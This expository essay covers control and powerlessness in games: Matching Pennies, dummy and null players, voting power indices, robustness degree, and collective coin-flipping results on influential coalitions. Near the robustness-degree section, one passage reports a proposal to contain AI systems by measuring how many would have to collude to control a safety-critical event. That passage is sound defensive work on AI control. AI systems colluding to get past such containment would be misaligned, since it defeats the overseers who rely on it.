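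Sevenster (2014), in *Linear Programming Tools for Analyzing Strategic Games of Independence-Friendly Logic and Applications*, discusses the "Matching Pennies sentence", which states that for every x there is a y, chosen without knowledge of x, that equals x. The sentence is true when there is only one object to choose from, because Eloise, who chooses y, can only match x. With two or more objects, it is neither true nor false.

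### Tossing the coin

A player who can't see the other coin may still decide at random which face to show. Suppose player 1 shows heads with probability p and player 2, independently, with probability q. Then

chance of a match = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If player 1 tosses a fair coin, p is 1/2 and the chance becomes q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2. Player 2's q cancels out, so player 2 cannot change this chance.

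No p other than 1/2 guarantees player 1 as high a chance of a match. If p is above 1/2, player 2 can show tails and reduce the chance of a match to 1 − p. For example, showing heads nine times in ten guarantees only a 1/10 chance. If p is below 1/2, player 2 can show heads and reduce the chance to p. The same calculation applies to a mismatch, so the best guaranteed chance of either result is 1/2.

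A player who tosses their coin removes the other player's influence over the odds, but still cannot force a result. If both players toss, neither can change the odds by switching to another method. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* identifies both players tossing as the game's only equilibrium. Once the coins have landed, each player is still pivotal, because turning over either coin would reverse the result.

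Together the players can set the probability of a match at any level. To make it 0.7, for example, player 1 can always show heads while player 2 shows heads with probability 0.7.

Player 1 can even announce the intention to toss. The *minimax theorem*, which von Neumann proved in 1928, applies to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. According to *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, it means that a player loses nothing by going first and revealing the probability of each move. But if player 1 reveals how the coin landed, player 2 can copy it or do the opposite.

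Ueda and Fujita (2025), in *Zero-determinant strategies in repeated continuously-relaxed games*, ask what else a player could fix in this way. They study repeated games in which a player's strategy can fix a relation between the players' average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. In their version, each player is a population whose members show either heads or tails, so the other side can observe the proportions.

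Player 1 wins a penny from player 2 on a match and loses one on a mismatch. If player 1 shows heads with probability p, player 2 expects to win 1 − 2p by showing heads and 2p − 1 by showing tails. To hold player 2's average winnings at r by switching between two mixes between rounds, player 1 needs one mix that keeps player 2's expected winnings at or below r, whichever face player 2 shows, and another that keeps them at or above r. The two expected amounts add up to 0, so the first requirement rules out any r below 0 and the second rules out any r above 0. Player 1 can therefore hold the average only at 0, which a fair coin achieves.

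A player has far more control over the opponent's payoff in the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, where each of two players can cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher payoff, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Ueda and Fujita show that one player can fix the other's average payoff at any level between the payoff for mutual defection and the payoff for mutual cooperation (1 to 3 in their numerical example). In Matching Pennies, a player can fix the opponent's average payoff only at zero, so cannot use it to reward or punish.

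The even split between match and mismatch depends on the pennies having two faces. Sevenster gives the value of the Matching Pennies sentence as 1/n with n objects to choose from. If two people each choose a number from 1 to 6, for example, someone who picks at random guarantees a 1/6 chance of a match and a 5/6 chance of a mismatch. Neither person can force either result, and both are pivotal in all 36 cells, since each can switch to the other's number or away from it. A player who can't force either result may therefore still be able to make one of them very likely.

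### Counting pennies instead of matches

*Higher-Order Game Theory* (2015) distinguishes two readings of the game. In one, the loser gives the winner a penny and the players care about the money, so one can ask how much each coalition can earn. In the other, which suits penalty kicks in football, only who wins matters. The two readings give different answers about dummies.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern calculated a coalition's worth by imagining it playing a zero-sum game against everyone else, as Nakayama recounts in *The Dawn of Modern Theory of Games*. *A substitute for the classical Neumann–Morgenstern characteristic function in cooperative differential games* (2019) describes this worth as the largest payoff the coalition can secure in the worst case.

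If players may randomise, each can secure an average payoff of 0 by tossing a fair coin, and neither can secure more. The pair's worth is also 0, because one player's gain is always the other's loss. Since v(1) = v(2) = v(both) = 0, neither player adds anything to any coalition. Both are therefore null players, even though neither is null with respect to whether the pennies match.

If players may not randomise, the most player 1 can secure is the best of the rows' worst results. A Stanford University teaching page illustrates this rule with a game in which player 1 gets 5 cents for certain by playing a nickel, or either wins or loses 25 cents by playing a quarter. The worst results are 5 and −25, so player 1 can secure 5. In Matching Pennies, the worst result is −1 in each of player 1's rows and each of player 2's columns, so v(1) = v(2) = −1, while v(both) is still 0.

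The players are no longer null. Player 1 contributes −1 by joining the empty coalition and 0 − (−1) = 1 by joining player 2. The Shapley value averages these two contributions and gives each player 0, as when both were null. In a simple game, a Shapley value of 0 identifies a dummy because no contribution is negative, but here a negative and a positive contribution cancel out.

Now suppose an outsider pays the winner 1 and the loser pays nothing. If the players can randomise, each can secure an average of 1/2 alone, and the two together always collect 1. Each adds exactly what they can secure alone, so both are dummies in the strict sense, like the street musician, but neither is null. If they can't randomise, each can secure only 0 alone, and only the pair can be sure of the prize.

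| What counts | v(1) | v(2) | v(both) | The two players are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennies, with randomising | 0 | 0 | 0 | null |
| Pennies, without randomising | −1 | −1 | 0 | neither null nor strict dummies |
| A prize of 1, with randomising | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | strict dummies, but not null |
| A prize of 1, without randomising | 0 | 0 | 1 | neither null nor strict dummies |

The last row is also what one gets by giving a coalition 1 if it can force a match and 0 if it cannot.

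One could also define a coalition's worth by beta-effectivity, as the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it can respond to their actions. If the players cannot randomise, each is then worth +1, because a player who knows the other's choice can always win the penny. These worths add up to 2, but the players' payoffs always add up to 0, so they cannot both receive +1. If the players can randomise, the minimax theorem implies that each player's worth under this definition equals the payoff that player can guarantee, which is 0.

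All of these calculations are correct. People who play hundreds of rounds for small change care about their average winnings, and a partner adds nothing to those. But a partner is indispensable to someone who has only one round to bring about a match, because an average doesn't guarantee the result of a single round. Whether a coin player is a dummy therefore depends on what one counts and on whether a guaranteed average is good enough.

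### Any number of coins

Two coins match when the number of heads is even, that is, 0 or 2. Put this way, the game extends to any number of players. Let n people each show heads or tails, and ask whether the total number of heads is even. (Children play a two-person version with fingers, under the name odds and evens.)

Every coalition short of all n players has full inability. Whatever faces its members choose, a player outside it can still make the total even or odd by choosing the right face, so the coalition cannot guarantee either result. All n players together have full control, since they can all show tails for an even total or have exactly one player show heads for an odd one.

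Each player is also pivotal in all 2^n profiles, because turning over one coin changes the number of heads by one. With five players, and heads counted as a yes vote, the game compares with ordinary voting rules as follows.

| Rule for five players | Profiles in which a player is pivotal, out of 32 | What one player can force | Smallest coalition with full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 32 for the dictator, 0 for the others | everything for the dictator, nothing for the others | 1 |
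| Majority | 12 | nothing | 3 |
| Unanimity | 2 | a no | 5 |
| Even number of heads | 32 | nothing | 5 |

The unanimity rule and the even-number rule both require all five players for full control. Under unanimity, any one player can force a no but is rarely pivotal. Under the even-number rule, every player is always pivotal, yet four players acting together can guarantee no more than a single player can.

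*Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010) describes a family of rules that connects the first and last rows. The outcome of each rule depends only on whether the number of yes votes in a certain group is odd or even. Everyone outside the group is a dummy. The whole group has full control, and any coalition that lacks one of its members has full inability. If the group has one member, the rule is a dictatorship. Each player added to the group raises the number of people needed for control by one, but every member remains pivotal in every profile.

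For coins with two faces, the even-number rule and its reverse are the only rules under which every coalition that leaves out at least one player has full inability. A coalition missing one player has full inability exactly when that player is always pivotal, so under such a rule every player must always be pivotal. If all the coins start as tails and some are turned over one at a time, each turn must reverse the result, so the result depends only on whether the number of turns is odd or even.

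Two of the variants carry over to games with more players. A single player who tosses a fair coin keeps the chance of an even number of heads at 1/2, even if all the others collude. If the players choose in turn and in full view, the last player has full control, however many came before. The last player only needs to know whether the number of heads so far is odd or even. If one earlier coin stays hidden, the last player cannot tell which it is and so cannot force either result.

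## Why lacking control alone does not make a player a dummy

Luxembourg under the 12-vote rule and a player in Matching Pennies both have full inability, but only Luxembourg was a dummy. The equation for a null player is awkward for comparing them, because it refers to the worth of coalitions, and the worth of a coin player depends on what one counts. In *Beyond Ability*, Wang defines dummies by what coalitions can force instead. Player i is a *dummy with respect to an event* if

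for every coalition C without i, C ∪ {i} can force the event exactly when C can.

In the committee [10; 7, 6, 2], four coalitions exclude the third member: the empty coalition, {1}, {2} and {1, 2}. Only {1, 2} can force a motion to pass, while all but the empty coalition can force it to fail. Adding the third member to any of the four does not change whether it can force either outcome. The third member is therefore a dummy with respect to both passage and failure. But the same person is not a dummy with respect to the vote that the minutes record beside their name, so under this definition a player is a dummy only with respect to a particular event.

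### From dummy to full inability, but not back

Suppose player i is a dummy with respect to both an event and its opposite, and that neither is certain to happen whatever the players do. Then i has full inability.

The proof uses only the empty coalition. By the definition, i alone can force the event exactly when the empty coalition can. The empty coalition can force only what is certain, and the event is not certain, so i cannot force it alone. The same reasoning applies to the event's opposite.

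The condition about certainty excludes a trivial case. If an event happens whatever anyone does, every coalition can force it, including the empty one. Each player is then a dummy with respect to that event, but none has full inability, since each can force the event alone. All the players together can force anything whose opposite is not certain, so the condition is equivalent to their having full control together.

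This also tells us something about the other players. If all the players together have full control and i adds nothing to any coalition, the others must have full control without i. So there is a chain of implications:

i is a dummy with respect to both sides → the remaining players have full control → i has full inability.

Neither implication can be reversed in general. In matching pennies, each player has full inability, but the other player does not have full control. In a three-person majority vote, any two voters have full control, but the third is still not a dummy. That voter can join either of the others to pass or defeat any motion, which neither could do alone.

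A player i with full inability need not be a dummy, because full inability depends only on what i adds to the empty coalition, while being a dummy depends on what i adds to all 2^(n−1) coalitions of the other players. In Matching Pennies, these are the empty coalition and the coalition containing only the other player. Joining the empty coalition adds no control, but joining the other player changes that coalition's full inability into full control.

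*A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021) requires a measure of voting power to give zero to every dummy and to nobody else. A measure based only on what each voter can force alone would fail this requirement, since it would give zero to all three voters in a majority vote among three people, even though none of them is a dummy.

### A dummy with respect to one side only

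A player can also be a dummy with respect to an event without being one with respect to its opposite. Suppose player j can either press a button that brings the event about or play Matching Pennies with player i. If they play and the coins match, the event happens.

| | j presses the button | j shows heads | j shows tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **i shows heads** | event | event | no event |
| **i shows tails** | event | no event | event |

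The coalitions then have the following powers.

| Coalition | Can force the event | Can prevent the event |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | no | no |
| i | no | no |
| j | yes | no |
| Both | yes | yes |

Adding i to a coalition never changes the middle column, because j can bring the event about alone and i contributes nothing when j is absent. So i is a dummy with respect to the event. But j cannot prevent the event alone, because i might show the same face as j even if j leaves the button untouched. The two can prevent it only by agreeing to show different faces, so i is indispensable for prevention.

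Suppose the event is a strike. Someone looking for the people who could cause it would be right to ignore i, but anyone who wanted to guarantee that no strike happens would need both i and j to cooperate.

### Putting powerless players together

A coalition made up only of null players is itself null. If its members join any coalition S one at a time, the worth stays the same at each step, so the group adds nothing to S. In a vote, if the group could turn a losing coalition into a winning one, the change would happen when some particular member joined, and that member would not be null. The same argument works for dummies with respect to an event, with "can force the event" in place of "wins".

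Dummies cannot affect the result, however many votes they have. In Nassau County in 1964, North Hempstead, Glen Cove and Long Beach were all dummies, although together they had 25 of the 115 votes, more than a fifth. Even if they always voted alike, they could never change a result.

Players who merely lack control alone differ from dummies, since two players in matching pennies or two voters in a three-person majority vote have full control together. In *A Logic of Inability*, Wang concludes more generally that separate coalitions can overcome their limits by cooperating.

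Some groups are not null even though their members can achieve nothing separately or together. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2025) gives an example with four players, A, B, C and D. A and B produce one unit of a good when they cooperate, C and D produce another, and no other pair produces anything. A and C produce nothing together, but both units are lost if they leave, whereas only one is lost if A and B leave.

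To reflect this, Kępczyński and Skibski value a group by removing its members one at a time and adding up each member's Shapley value just before it is removed. Every player starts with a value of 1/2. C is still worth 1/2 after A is removed, so A and C score 1 as a group. B becomes null once A is removed, so A and B score only 1/2. A group of null players scores 0, because removing a null player never changes what the others are worth.

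Luxembourg was a dummy under the 12-vote rule, but its Shapley-Shubik index rose to 0.1 if the Benelux countries voted as a bloc. This is consistent with the rule about null players because Luxembourg's partners were not dummies, so the bloc was not a coalition of null players.

The agreement to vote together also changed the game, since Luxembourg could now decide how the bloc voted when its partners disagreed. Luxembourg's own vote was still useless. If Belgium had taken it over, the Council would have been [12; 4, 4, 4, 3, 2], in which two large states and Belgium still have only 11 votes. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) gives the general rule that annexing a dummy leaves every player's Penrose-Banzhaf index unchanged. Luxembourg gained from the bloc because it acquired a say over its partners' four votes, which did count. The three Nassau dummies could not have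 gained this way, since a bloc would have given each of them a say only over the others' useless votes.

*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) proves that it is hard to tell whether a player benefits from annexing another. The proof turns a list of whole numbers into a voting game with two extra players. If the list cannot be split into two groups with the same sum, both extra players are dummies, and one gains nothing by annexing the other. If it can, annexation raises the annexing player's Penrose-Banzhaf index. A fast method for telling when annexation is beneficial would therefore also solve the partition problem, which is to decide whether such a split exists.

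### Why votes are determined and Matching Pennies is not

In a vote on a single motion, a coalition can force the motion to pass exactly when the remaining players cannot force it to fail, so whether the motion passes is a determined event.

Suppose C is a winning coalition. If all its members vote yes, the motion passes whatever the others do, because additional yes votes never turn a win into a loss. The others therefore cannot force it to fail. Now suppose C is a losing coalition. If everyone outside C votes no, only members of C can vote yes, and their votes are not enough to pass the motion. The others can therefore force it to fail, and C cannot force it through.

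The proof works because the players outside C have one joint action, voting no, that is the best way to stop the motion whatever C does. Matching Pennies has no such action, because a player who wants to prevent a match has to show tails against heads and heads against tails.

Writers on voting describe the power to block with the *dual game*, in which a coalition wins exactly when the remaining players lose in the original game. Abe (2026), in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, interprets the dual game's winning coalitions as those that can block the others from winning. In the dual of [10; 7, 6, 2], for example, players 1 and 2 each win alone because each can block a motion in the original game, but player 3 is null in both games.

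A null player is also null in the dual game. Player i could add to C's power to block only if i's leaving the other side reduced that side's power to pass a motion, and a null player's leaving never does. So in a vote, a player who is a dummy for passing a motion is never needed to block one. A dummy can be needed to block in the game with the button because that game's event is not determined.

The Shapley-Shubik index is the same in a game and its dual. *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value* (2018) notes that Shapley and Shubik had already remarked that one can calculate the index by having everyone vote no instead of yes. In [51; 50, 49, 1], a motion fails once 50 votes are against it.

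| Order of voting | Pivotal if all vote yes | Pivotal if all vote no |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | A |
| A, C, B | C | A |
| B, A, C | A | A |
| B, C, A | A | C |
| C, A, B | A | A |
| C, B, A | A | B |

The pivotal player differs between the columns in four of the six orderings, but in each column A is pivotal four times and B and C once each.

If a coalition C has full inability over a determined event, the remaining players have full control over it. Because C cannot force the event, the others can force its opposite, and because C cannot force the opposite, the others can force the event. In a three-person majority vote, for instance, one voter has no control because the other two can together force either result. In Matching Pennies, a match is not a determined event, and neither player can force a match or a mismatch.

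When an event is determined, if a coalition can either pass or block a motion but not both, the remaining players have the same single power. In the EEC Council, Germany and the Netherlands had 6 votes and the other four states had 11, so each side could block a motion but neither could pass one. In [1; 1, 1], each player can pass a motion but not block one. Valentiner and Volić (2025), in *The topology of simple games*, call a simple game *constant-sum* if exactly one side wins in every split. Every coalition in such a game has either full control or full inability, as in the three-person majority.

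Whether an event is determined depends on the event as well as the procedure. When two committee members vote on a motion, its passage is a determined event, but whether they vote the same way is not, because that is Matching Pennies with yes and no in place of heads and tails. So even under ordinary voting rules, neither of the two members has control over whether the vote is unanimous.

An event can also be undetermined even when some player can force it or its opposite. In the game with the button, j can force the event, but it is not determined, because i cannot force it and j cannot force its opposite.

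Every event is also determined when players take turns and everyone can see the earlier moves, because all such game forms are tight, a result included in *Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies*. One example is Matching Pennies when the second player sees the first coin before choosing.

The table compares four players who cannot pass a motion, or guarantee a match, by themselves.

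| Player | Power alone | Power of the remaining players | How often the player is pivotal | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg, 12-vote rule | full inability | full control | never | yes |
| Voter in a three-person majority | full inability | full control | in half of the ways the others can vote | no |
| Veto holder who cannot pass a motion alone | can only block | can only block | sometimes | no |
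| Player in Matching Pennies | full inability | full inability | always | no |

Luxembourg and the majority voter have the same entries for their own power and for the remaining players' power, so comparing a player with everyone else is not enough to identify a dummy. The difference appears only in coalitions of intermediate size, such as the majority voter and one of the other two voters.

### How many players it takes to control anything

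Coalitions never lose power as they grow, so one can ask how many players a coalition needs to escape full inability. Wang considers the coalitions that can force an event or its opposite but contain no smaller coalition that can do either. The size of the smallest of these is the game's *robustness degree*. A game is *k-robust* if its robustness degree is greater than k, so no coalition of k or fewer players can force the event or its opposite.

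Under unanimity, the robustness degree is 1, because any voter can block a motion. Under majority rule with three voters, it is 2. If n voters have one vote each and the quota is q, it takes q voters to pass a motion and n − q + 1 to block one, so the robustness degree is the smaller of the two numbers.

In the EEC Council, the member states had 17 votes in total and a proposal needed 12 to pass, so 6 votes could block it. No state had 6 votes alone, but a large state had exactly 6 together with either Belgium or the Netherlands, and two large states had 8. The robustness degree was therefore 2. Nine pairs of states could block a proposal, and none of them included Luxembourg. The three Benelux countries together had only 5 votes, so they could not block a proposal either.

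When the Council also required four states to agree, any three could block. The robustness degree was still 2, but the three Benelux countries became a tenth minimal blocking coalition, which could not block without Luxembourg.

Suppose n players each show a coin, and the event is that the number of heads is even. The robustness degree is then n, because any player outside a coalition can still change the result.

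| Rule | Smallest coalition that can force anything | What it can force | Smallest coalition with full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, n voters | 1 | failure | n |
| Majority of three | 2 | passage or failure | 2 |
| EEC Council, 12-vote rule | 2 | failure | 3 |
| Even number of heads, n players | n | an even or an odd total | n |

As the table shows, a coalition that escapes full inability may still be far from full control, especially under unanimity.

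With more than one player, every voting rule has a lower robustness degree than the coin game. Suppose the players are split into two groups, as equal in size as possible. If the first group cannot force the motion through, the second can force it to fail, because the event is determined. At least one of the groups therefore does not have full inability, so the robustness degree is at most half the number of players, rounded up. For nine voters it is at most five, whatever their weights and the quota, compared with nine for nine coins.

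If a coalition has full inability, so does every smaller coalition within it, so we can check that a game is k-robust by examining only the coalitions with exactly k members. With nine players and k = 4, that means checking 126 coalitions instead of all 255 with one to four members.

Wang proposes using the robustness degree to contain AI systems, by measuring how many of them would have to collude to control a safety-critical event. The systems' inability to control the event does not ensure a good outcome, so Wang recommends combining it with a guarantee that trusted supervisors can enforce one.

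The coin game shows why such a guarantee is needed. With nine players, eight conspirators cannot guarantee an odd number of heads, and eight honest players cannot guarantee an even number if the ninth wants to stop them.

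## How far a partial coalition can sway an outcome it cannot guarantee

In a majority vote with 101 voters, it takes 51 to guarantee that a motion passes. Ten voters who all vote yes cannot guarantee it, because the other 91 might all vote no. But if each of the 91 votes by coin toss, about half of them will probably vote yes, and the motion will usually pass.

A single voter is pivotal when the other 100 split evenly. Those 100 can vote in 2^100 ways, of which C(100, 50) have exactly 50 yes votes, so the chance is

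C(100, 50)/2^100 ≈ 0.08.

This is the voter's Penrose-Banzhaf index. By voting yes, the voter raises the motion's chance of passing from 50% to 54%.

Ten voters acting together need 41 more yes votes to pass a motion, or 41 more no votes to defeat it. They decide the result whenever the other 91 voters cast between 41 and 50 yes votes, which happens about 71% of the time. The others decide the result in the remaining 29% of cases, but half of those go the way the ten want, so the ten win about 85% of the time overall.

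Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, approximates the chance that m voters out of n decide the result as

2Φ(m/√(n − m)) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity is at most x standard deviations above its mean. With m = 10 and n = 101, m/√(n − m) is about 1.05 and the formula again gives 0.71.

| Voters acting together | Chance that they decide the result | Chance that they get their way |
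|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 54% |
| 5 | 39% | 69% |
| 10 | 71% | 85% |
| 20 | 97% | 99% |
| 51 | 100% | 100% |

Fifty voters still have no guarantee, but they lose only if all 51 others vote against them. The chance of that is 1 in 2^51, or about one in two quadrillion.

In the formula, a coalition's chance of winning depends on its size relative to the square root of the number of voters, n. A coalition of about √n voters wins 84% of the time in a large electorate, so reaching that rate takes 100 voters among 10,001 and 1,000 among 1,000,001. The lecture notes *Introduction to Boolean Analysis* (2025) describe the same fact in terms of bribery, where bribing some fixed multiple of √n people is enough to sway a majority vote.

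These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the other voters decide by fair coin toss. If each of them instead says yes with probability 0.6, ten opponents of a motion defeat it only about 19% of the time, compared with 2% if those ten voted like everyone else. Twenty opponents defeat it about two-thirds of the time.

Gelman also considers such a coalition when its members first take a majority vote among themselves. With nine voters and no coalitions, each voter has a 27% chance of being decisive. If three of them form a coalition, their chance rises to 39% and everyone else's falls to 16%. If the other six then form two coalitions of three, each of the nine has a 25% chance, which is lower than with no coalitions. Gelman compares this to the Prisoner's Dilemma because each group gains by forming a coalition, but all of them lose when every group does so.

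### Flipping a coin together

Computer scientists reached the same question by asking how a network of computers can generate a random bit when some of them may be faulty or controlled by an attacker. Ben-Or and Linial (1985), in *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*, treated this as a voting problem. Each honest player tosses a fair coin and announces the result, and a voting rule turns the announcements into a yes or no. The dishonest players act together and, in the worst case, hear all the honest announcements before making their own. A good rule keeps the outcome close to 50–50 even in that case.

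Ben-Or and Linial defined a coalition's *influence* as the chance that the result is still open once everyone outside the coalition has voted at random. Under majority rule, the ten voters out of 101 have an influence of 0.71. In *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions* (1988), Kahn, Kalai and Linial divided this number into two parts. The influence *towards yes* is the amount by which the coalition can raise the chance of a yes, and the influence *towards no* is the same for a no. For the ten voters, each part is about 0.35. In a *balanced* vote, where yes and no are equally likely under random voting, neither part can exceed 0.5.

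A coalition may owe all its influence to one member. A dictator and ten dummies have an influence of 1 as a group, but the dummies contribute none of it. Przybyłowski (2024) studies a *joint influence* that excludes such cases. It is the chance that, once everyone outside the coalition has voted, the result still depends on every member. For the dictator and the dummies it is 0. Under majority rule it equals the ordinary influence, because whenever the coalition can still change the result, each member is pivotal for some combination of the other members' votes.

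The simplest way to flip a coin together is to let one player do it, but then an attacker needs to corrupt only that player. *Parity*, the even-number rule from the coin game, is no safer against an attacker who votes last, because every player is always pivotal.

Ben-Or and Linial's *tribes* rule gives each player less influence than a majority vote does. Suppose 110 players are divided into 22 tribes of five, and the motion passes if at least one tribe votes yes unanimously. Each tribe does so with probability 1/32, so the chance that none does is (31/32)^22, or just under 0.5. A player is pivotal only if the other four members of the tribe all vote yes and no other tribe is unanimous for yes. The chance of that is (1/16) × (31/32)^21, or about 0.03, less than half a voter's chance of being pivotal in a majority vote of similar size.

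The table shows how many players an attacker needs to get each result at least 95% of the time, if those players are the best placed and vote last.

| Rule | Influence of one player | Players needed for a yes | Players needed for a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | 1 for the dictator, 0 for the others | 1 | 1 |
| Parity, 101 players | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority, 101 players | 0.08 | 16 | 16 |
| Tribes, 110 players | 0.03 | 5 | 21 |

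So low individual influence does not protect a rule from small coalitions. One complete tribe can even guarantee a yes, while guaranteeing a no takes a member of every tribe. For larger n, tribes of roughly log n players keep the vote balanced, so about log n players can force a yes, but forcing a no takes about n/log n.

### The theorem of Kahn, Kalai and Linial

Under the tribes rule, each player's influence is of the order of log n/n. Cherniavsky and Rudra (2005), in *More on the influence of variables on boolean functions*, their notes on a lecture by Linial, explain that no balanced rule can do better. Ben-Or and Linial had conjectured this, and Kahn and colleagues proved it:

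If a vote among n players comes out yes with probability p ≤ 1/2 under random voting, some player has an influence of at least C × p × (log n)/n, where C is a positive constant that is the same for every voting rule.

The average influence in a balanced vote was already known to be at least 1/n. A dictatorship has exactly this average, with all the influence belonging to one player. The theorem adds a factor of log n, which means that the players cannot share this minimum equally.

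The proof writes a voting rule as a sum of parities. If yes is +1 and no is −1, the majority of three votes x, y and z is

½x + ½y + ½z − ½xyz.

The squares of the coefficients always add up to 1, and a player's influence is the sum of the squares for the terms that contain that player. Here x appears in two terms, so its influence is ¼ + ¼ = ½, the chance that the other two voters disagree. Suppose every player in a large balanced vote had very little influence. A term with many players adds to the influence of each of them, so most of the total of 1 would have to come from terms with few players. But Kahn and colleagues used an inequality proved by William Beckner to show that a player who is rarely pivotal contributes very little through such terms. These conclusions contradict each other, so some player must have more influence.

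A coalition can be built one player at a time. Suppose first that an extra yes vote never turns a yes outcome into a no. Making a player vote yes then raises the chance of a yes outcome by half that player's influence, as it did from 50% to 54% in the majority vote. We can repeat this with the most influential remaining player. While a no is still reasonably likely, each step adds on the order of log n/n to the chance of a yes, so about n/log n steps are enough. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani (2026) state the consequence in *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions*. For every ε > 0 there is a constant K such that, in any balanced vote and for either result, some coalition of at most K × n/log n players can bring about that result with probability at least 1 − ε.

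The same holds for rules under which changing a vote from no to yes can change the outcome from yes to no. Kahn and colleagues show that any rule has a counterpart where this cannot happen, with the same chance of a yes outcome and no more influence for any coalition.

The coalition's share of the electorate, K/log n, shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no balanced rule can protect a very large vote against every coalition of, say, 1% of the voters. The share shrinks slowly, because the base-2 logarithm is about 20 for a million voters and only 30 for a billion. The theorem does not specify the constant K, so it is of little use for a committee of nine. It also guarantees only that some coalition of this size has the influence, not that all of them do, since a coalition of dummies has none.

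A coalition's influence also depends on how evenly the rule balances yes and no. If a yes needs all 101 votes and each voter chooses at random, a coalition of 50 that votes yes raises the chance of a yes only from 1 in 2^101 to 1 in 2^51. *Influential Coalitions for Boolean Functions I* (2024) constructs less extreme rules in which even a coalition of nearly half the players can barely raise the chance of a yes.

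The votes must also be independent, though yes and no need not be equally likely. *Biasing Boolean Functions and Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols over Arbitrary Product Distributions* (2019) covers voters who each have their own probability of voting yes, and shows that a coalition of order n × log log n/log n can still bring about at least one of the two results. Independence between each pair of votes is not enough. *The Player's Effect* (Gradwohl, Reingold and colleagues, 2008) constructs a balanced vote in which any two votes are independent and an extra yes vote never turns a yes result into a no, yet no player is ever pivotal.

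### Rules that resist larger coalitions

A coalition of about √n players can sway a majority vote, far fewer than the n/log n that the theorem allows. Ben-Or and Linial found that nesting small majorities makes the outcome harder to sway. For example, 6,561 players (3^8) could vote in groups of three, with each group's majority counting as one vote in a group of three at the next level, and so on for eight levels.

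In a group of three with one open vote, the result is open only when the other two votes differ, which happens half the time. With two or three open votes, it is always open. So the chance that a group's result is open is at most half the expected number of open votes in it, and that expected number at least halves at each level. After eight levels, a coalition of 81 players has an influence of at most 81/2^8, or about 0.32, and gets its way at most 66% of the time. Under simple majority rule, 81 voters out of 6,561 would get their way 84% of the time.

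Simple majority is much safer against a coalition that wants to guarantee the result. Such a coalition needs 3,281 voters under simple majority but only 256 under the nested rule, two from each group that matters at every level. Which rule is safer therefore depends on whether the coalition needs certainty or would accept good odds.

In 1993 Miklós Ajtai and Nathan Linial came close to the limit. They proved that for every δ > 0 there are a constant c > 0 and almost balanced rules under which no coalition of up to c × n/(log n)² players can change the chance of either result by more than δ. Their construction was random and did not yield an efficiently computable rule. Meka supplied one in *Explicit resilient functions matching Ajtai-Linial* (2015). Meka's rule divides the players into tribes in many different ways and passes a motion only if every division has a tribe that votes yes unanimously.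 Controlling one whole tribe therefore secures the required unanimous vote in only one division.

A gap of a factor of log n remains between the coalition sizes these rules withstand and those Kahn and colleagues showed to be sufficient. Chattopadhyay, Ringach and colleagues call closing it a major question in *Improved Bounds for Coin Flipping, Leader Election, and Random Selection* (2025), and Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani still cited the same two bounds for yes-or-no votes in September 2026.

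Voting in several rounds can protect against larger coalitions. Chattopadhyay and colleagues give a two-round procedure, with one yes or no per player in each round, that withstands coalitions of the order of n/(log n × (log log n)²), more than Ajtai and Linial's single round can. They also prove that every such two-round procedure has a coalition of the order of n/log log n that can get one of the results 99% of the time. The number of rounds has to grow with n, though extremely slowly, to withstand coalitions of a fixed share of the players, such as 1%. It is roughly the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm of n to reach 1, which is 4 for 65,536 players. Alon and Naor (1993) proved in *Coin-flipping games immune against linear-sized coalitions* that some long procedures limit a coalition's influence to at most a constant times its share of the players. No number of rounds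 protects against a coalition of half the players.

### Longer messages

Players could also announce more than a yes or no, such as the roll of a die. Suppose 100 players each roll a die numbered 0 to 99 and announce the number, and the result is yes if nobody announces a 0. The chance of a yes is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Any one player can force a no by announcing a 0. But ten players who want a yes can raise its chance only to 0.99^90, or about 40%, because the other 90 must still avoid rolling a 0.

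Each player in this game has an influence of 0.37, nearly all of it towards no. The method of building a coalition one player at a time therefore fails, since even a very influential player may barely raise the chance of a yes. In 1992 Jean Bourgain and colleagues proved that the theorem about single players also holds for longer messages, and they stated that the result about coalitions followed as before. Friedgut (2026), in *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem*, recalls discovering as a graduate student that an example in their own paper refuted the claim about coalitions.

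Friedgut later conjectured that a small coalition can always force at least one of the two results. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani proved this in 2026, with a coalition of the order of n/√(log n) players, however long the messages. Their proof picks players one at a time and fixes each at the message most favourable to a no, as long as this lowers the chance of a yes by a set minimum. If a yes becomes very unlikely, the chosen players form the coalition. If the process stops before then, the remaining players together have little influence towards no, and a theorem of Hamed Hatami implies that at most √n players can almost always get a yes.

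Friedgut soon reduced the number to C × n/(ε × log n) for a success rate of 1 − ε. For a fixed ε, this is the same order as for yes-or-no votes. ChatGPT-6 Astra found the proof after Friedgut suggested which tools to try.

### What it is worth to see the other votes

The definition of influence lets the coalition vote last, knowing all the other votes. This makes influence the counterpart of beta-effectiveness, with a probability in place of a guarantee. When an extra yes vote can never turn a yes outcome into a no, a coalition that wants a yes can do no better than vote yes, whatever the others have done. The ten voters out of 101 therefore win 85% of the time even without seeing the other votes. For the same reason, alpha- and beta-effectiveness coincide in such votes.

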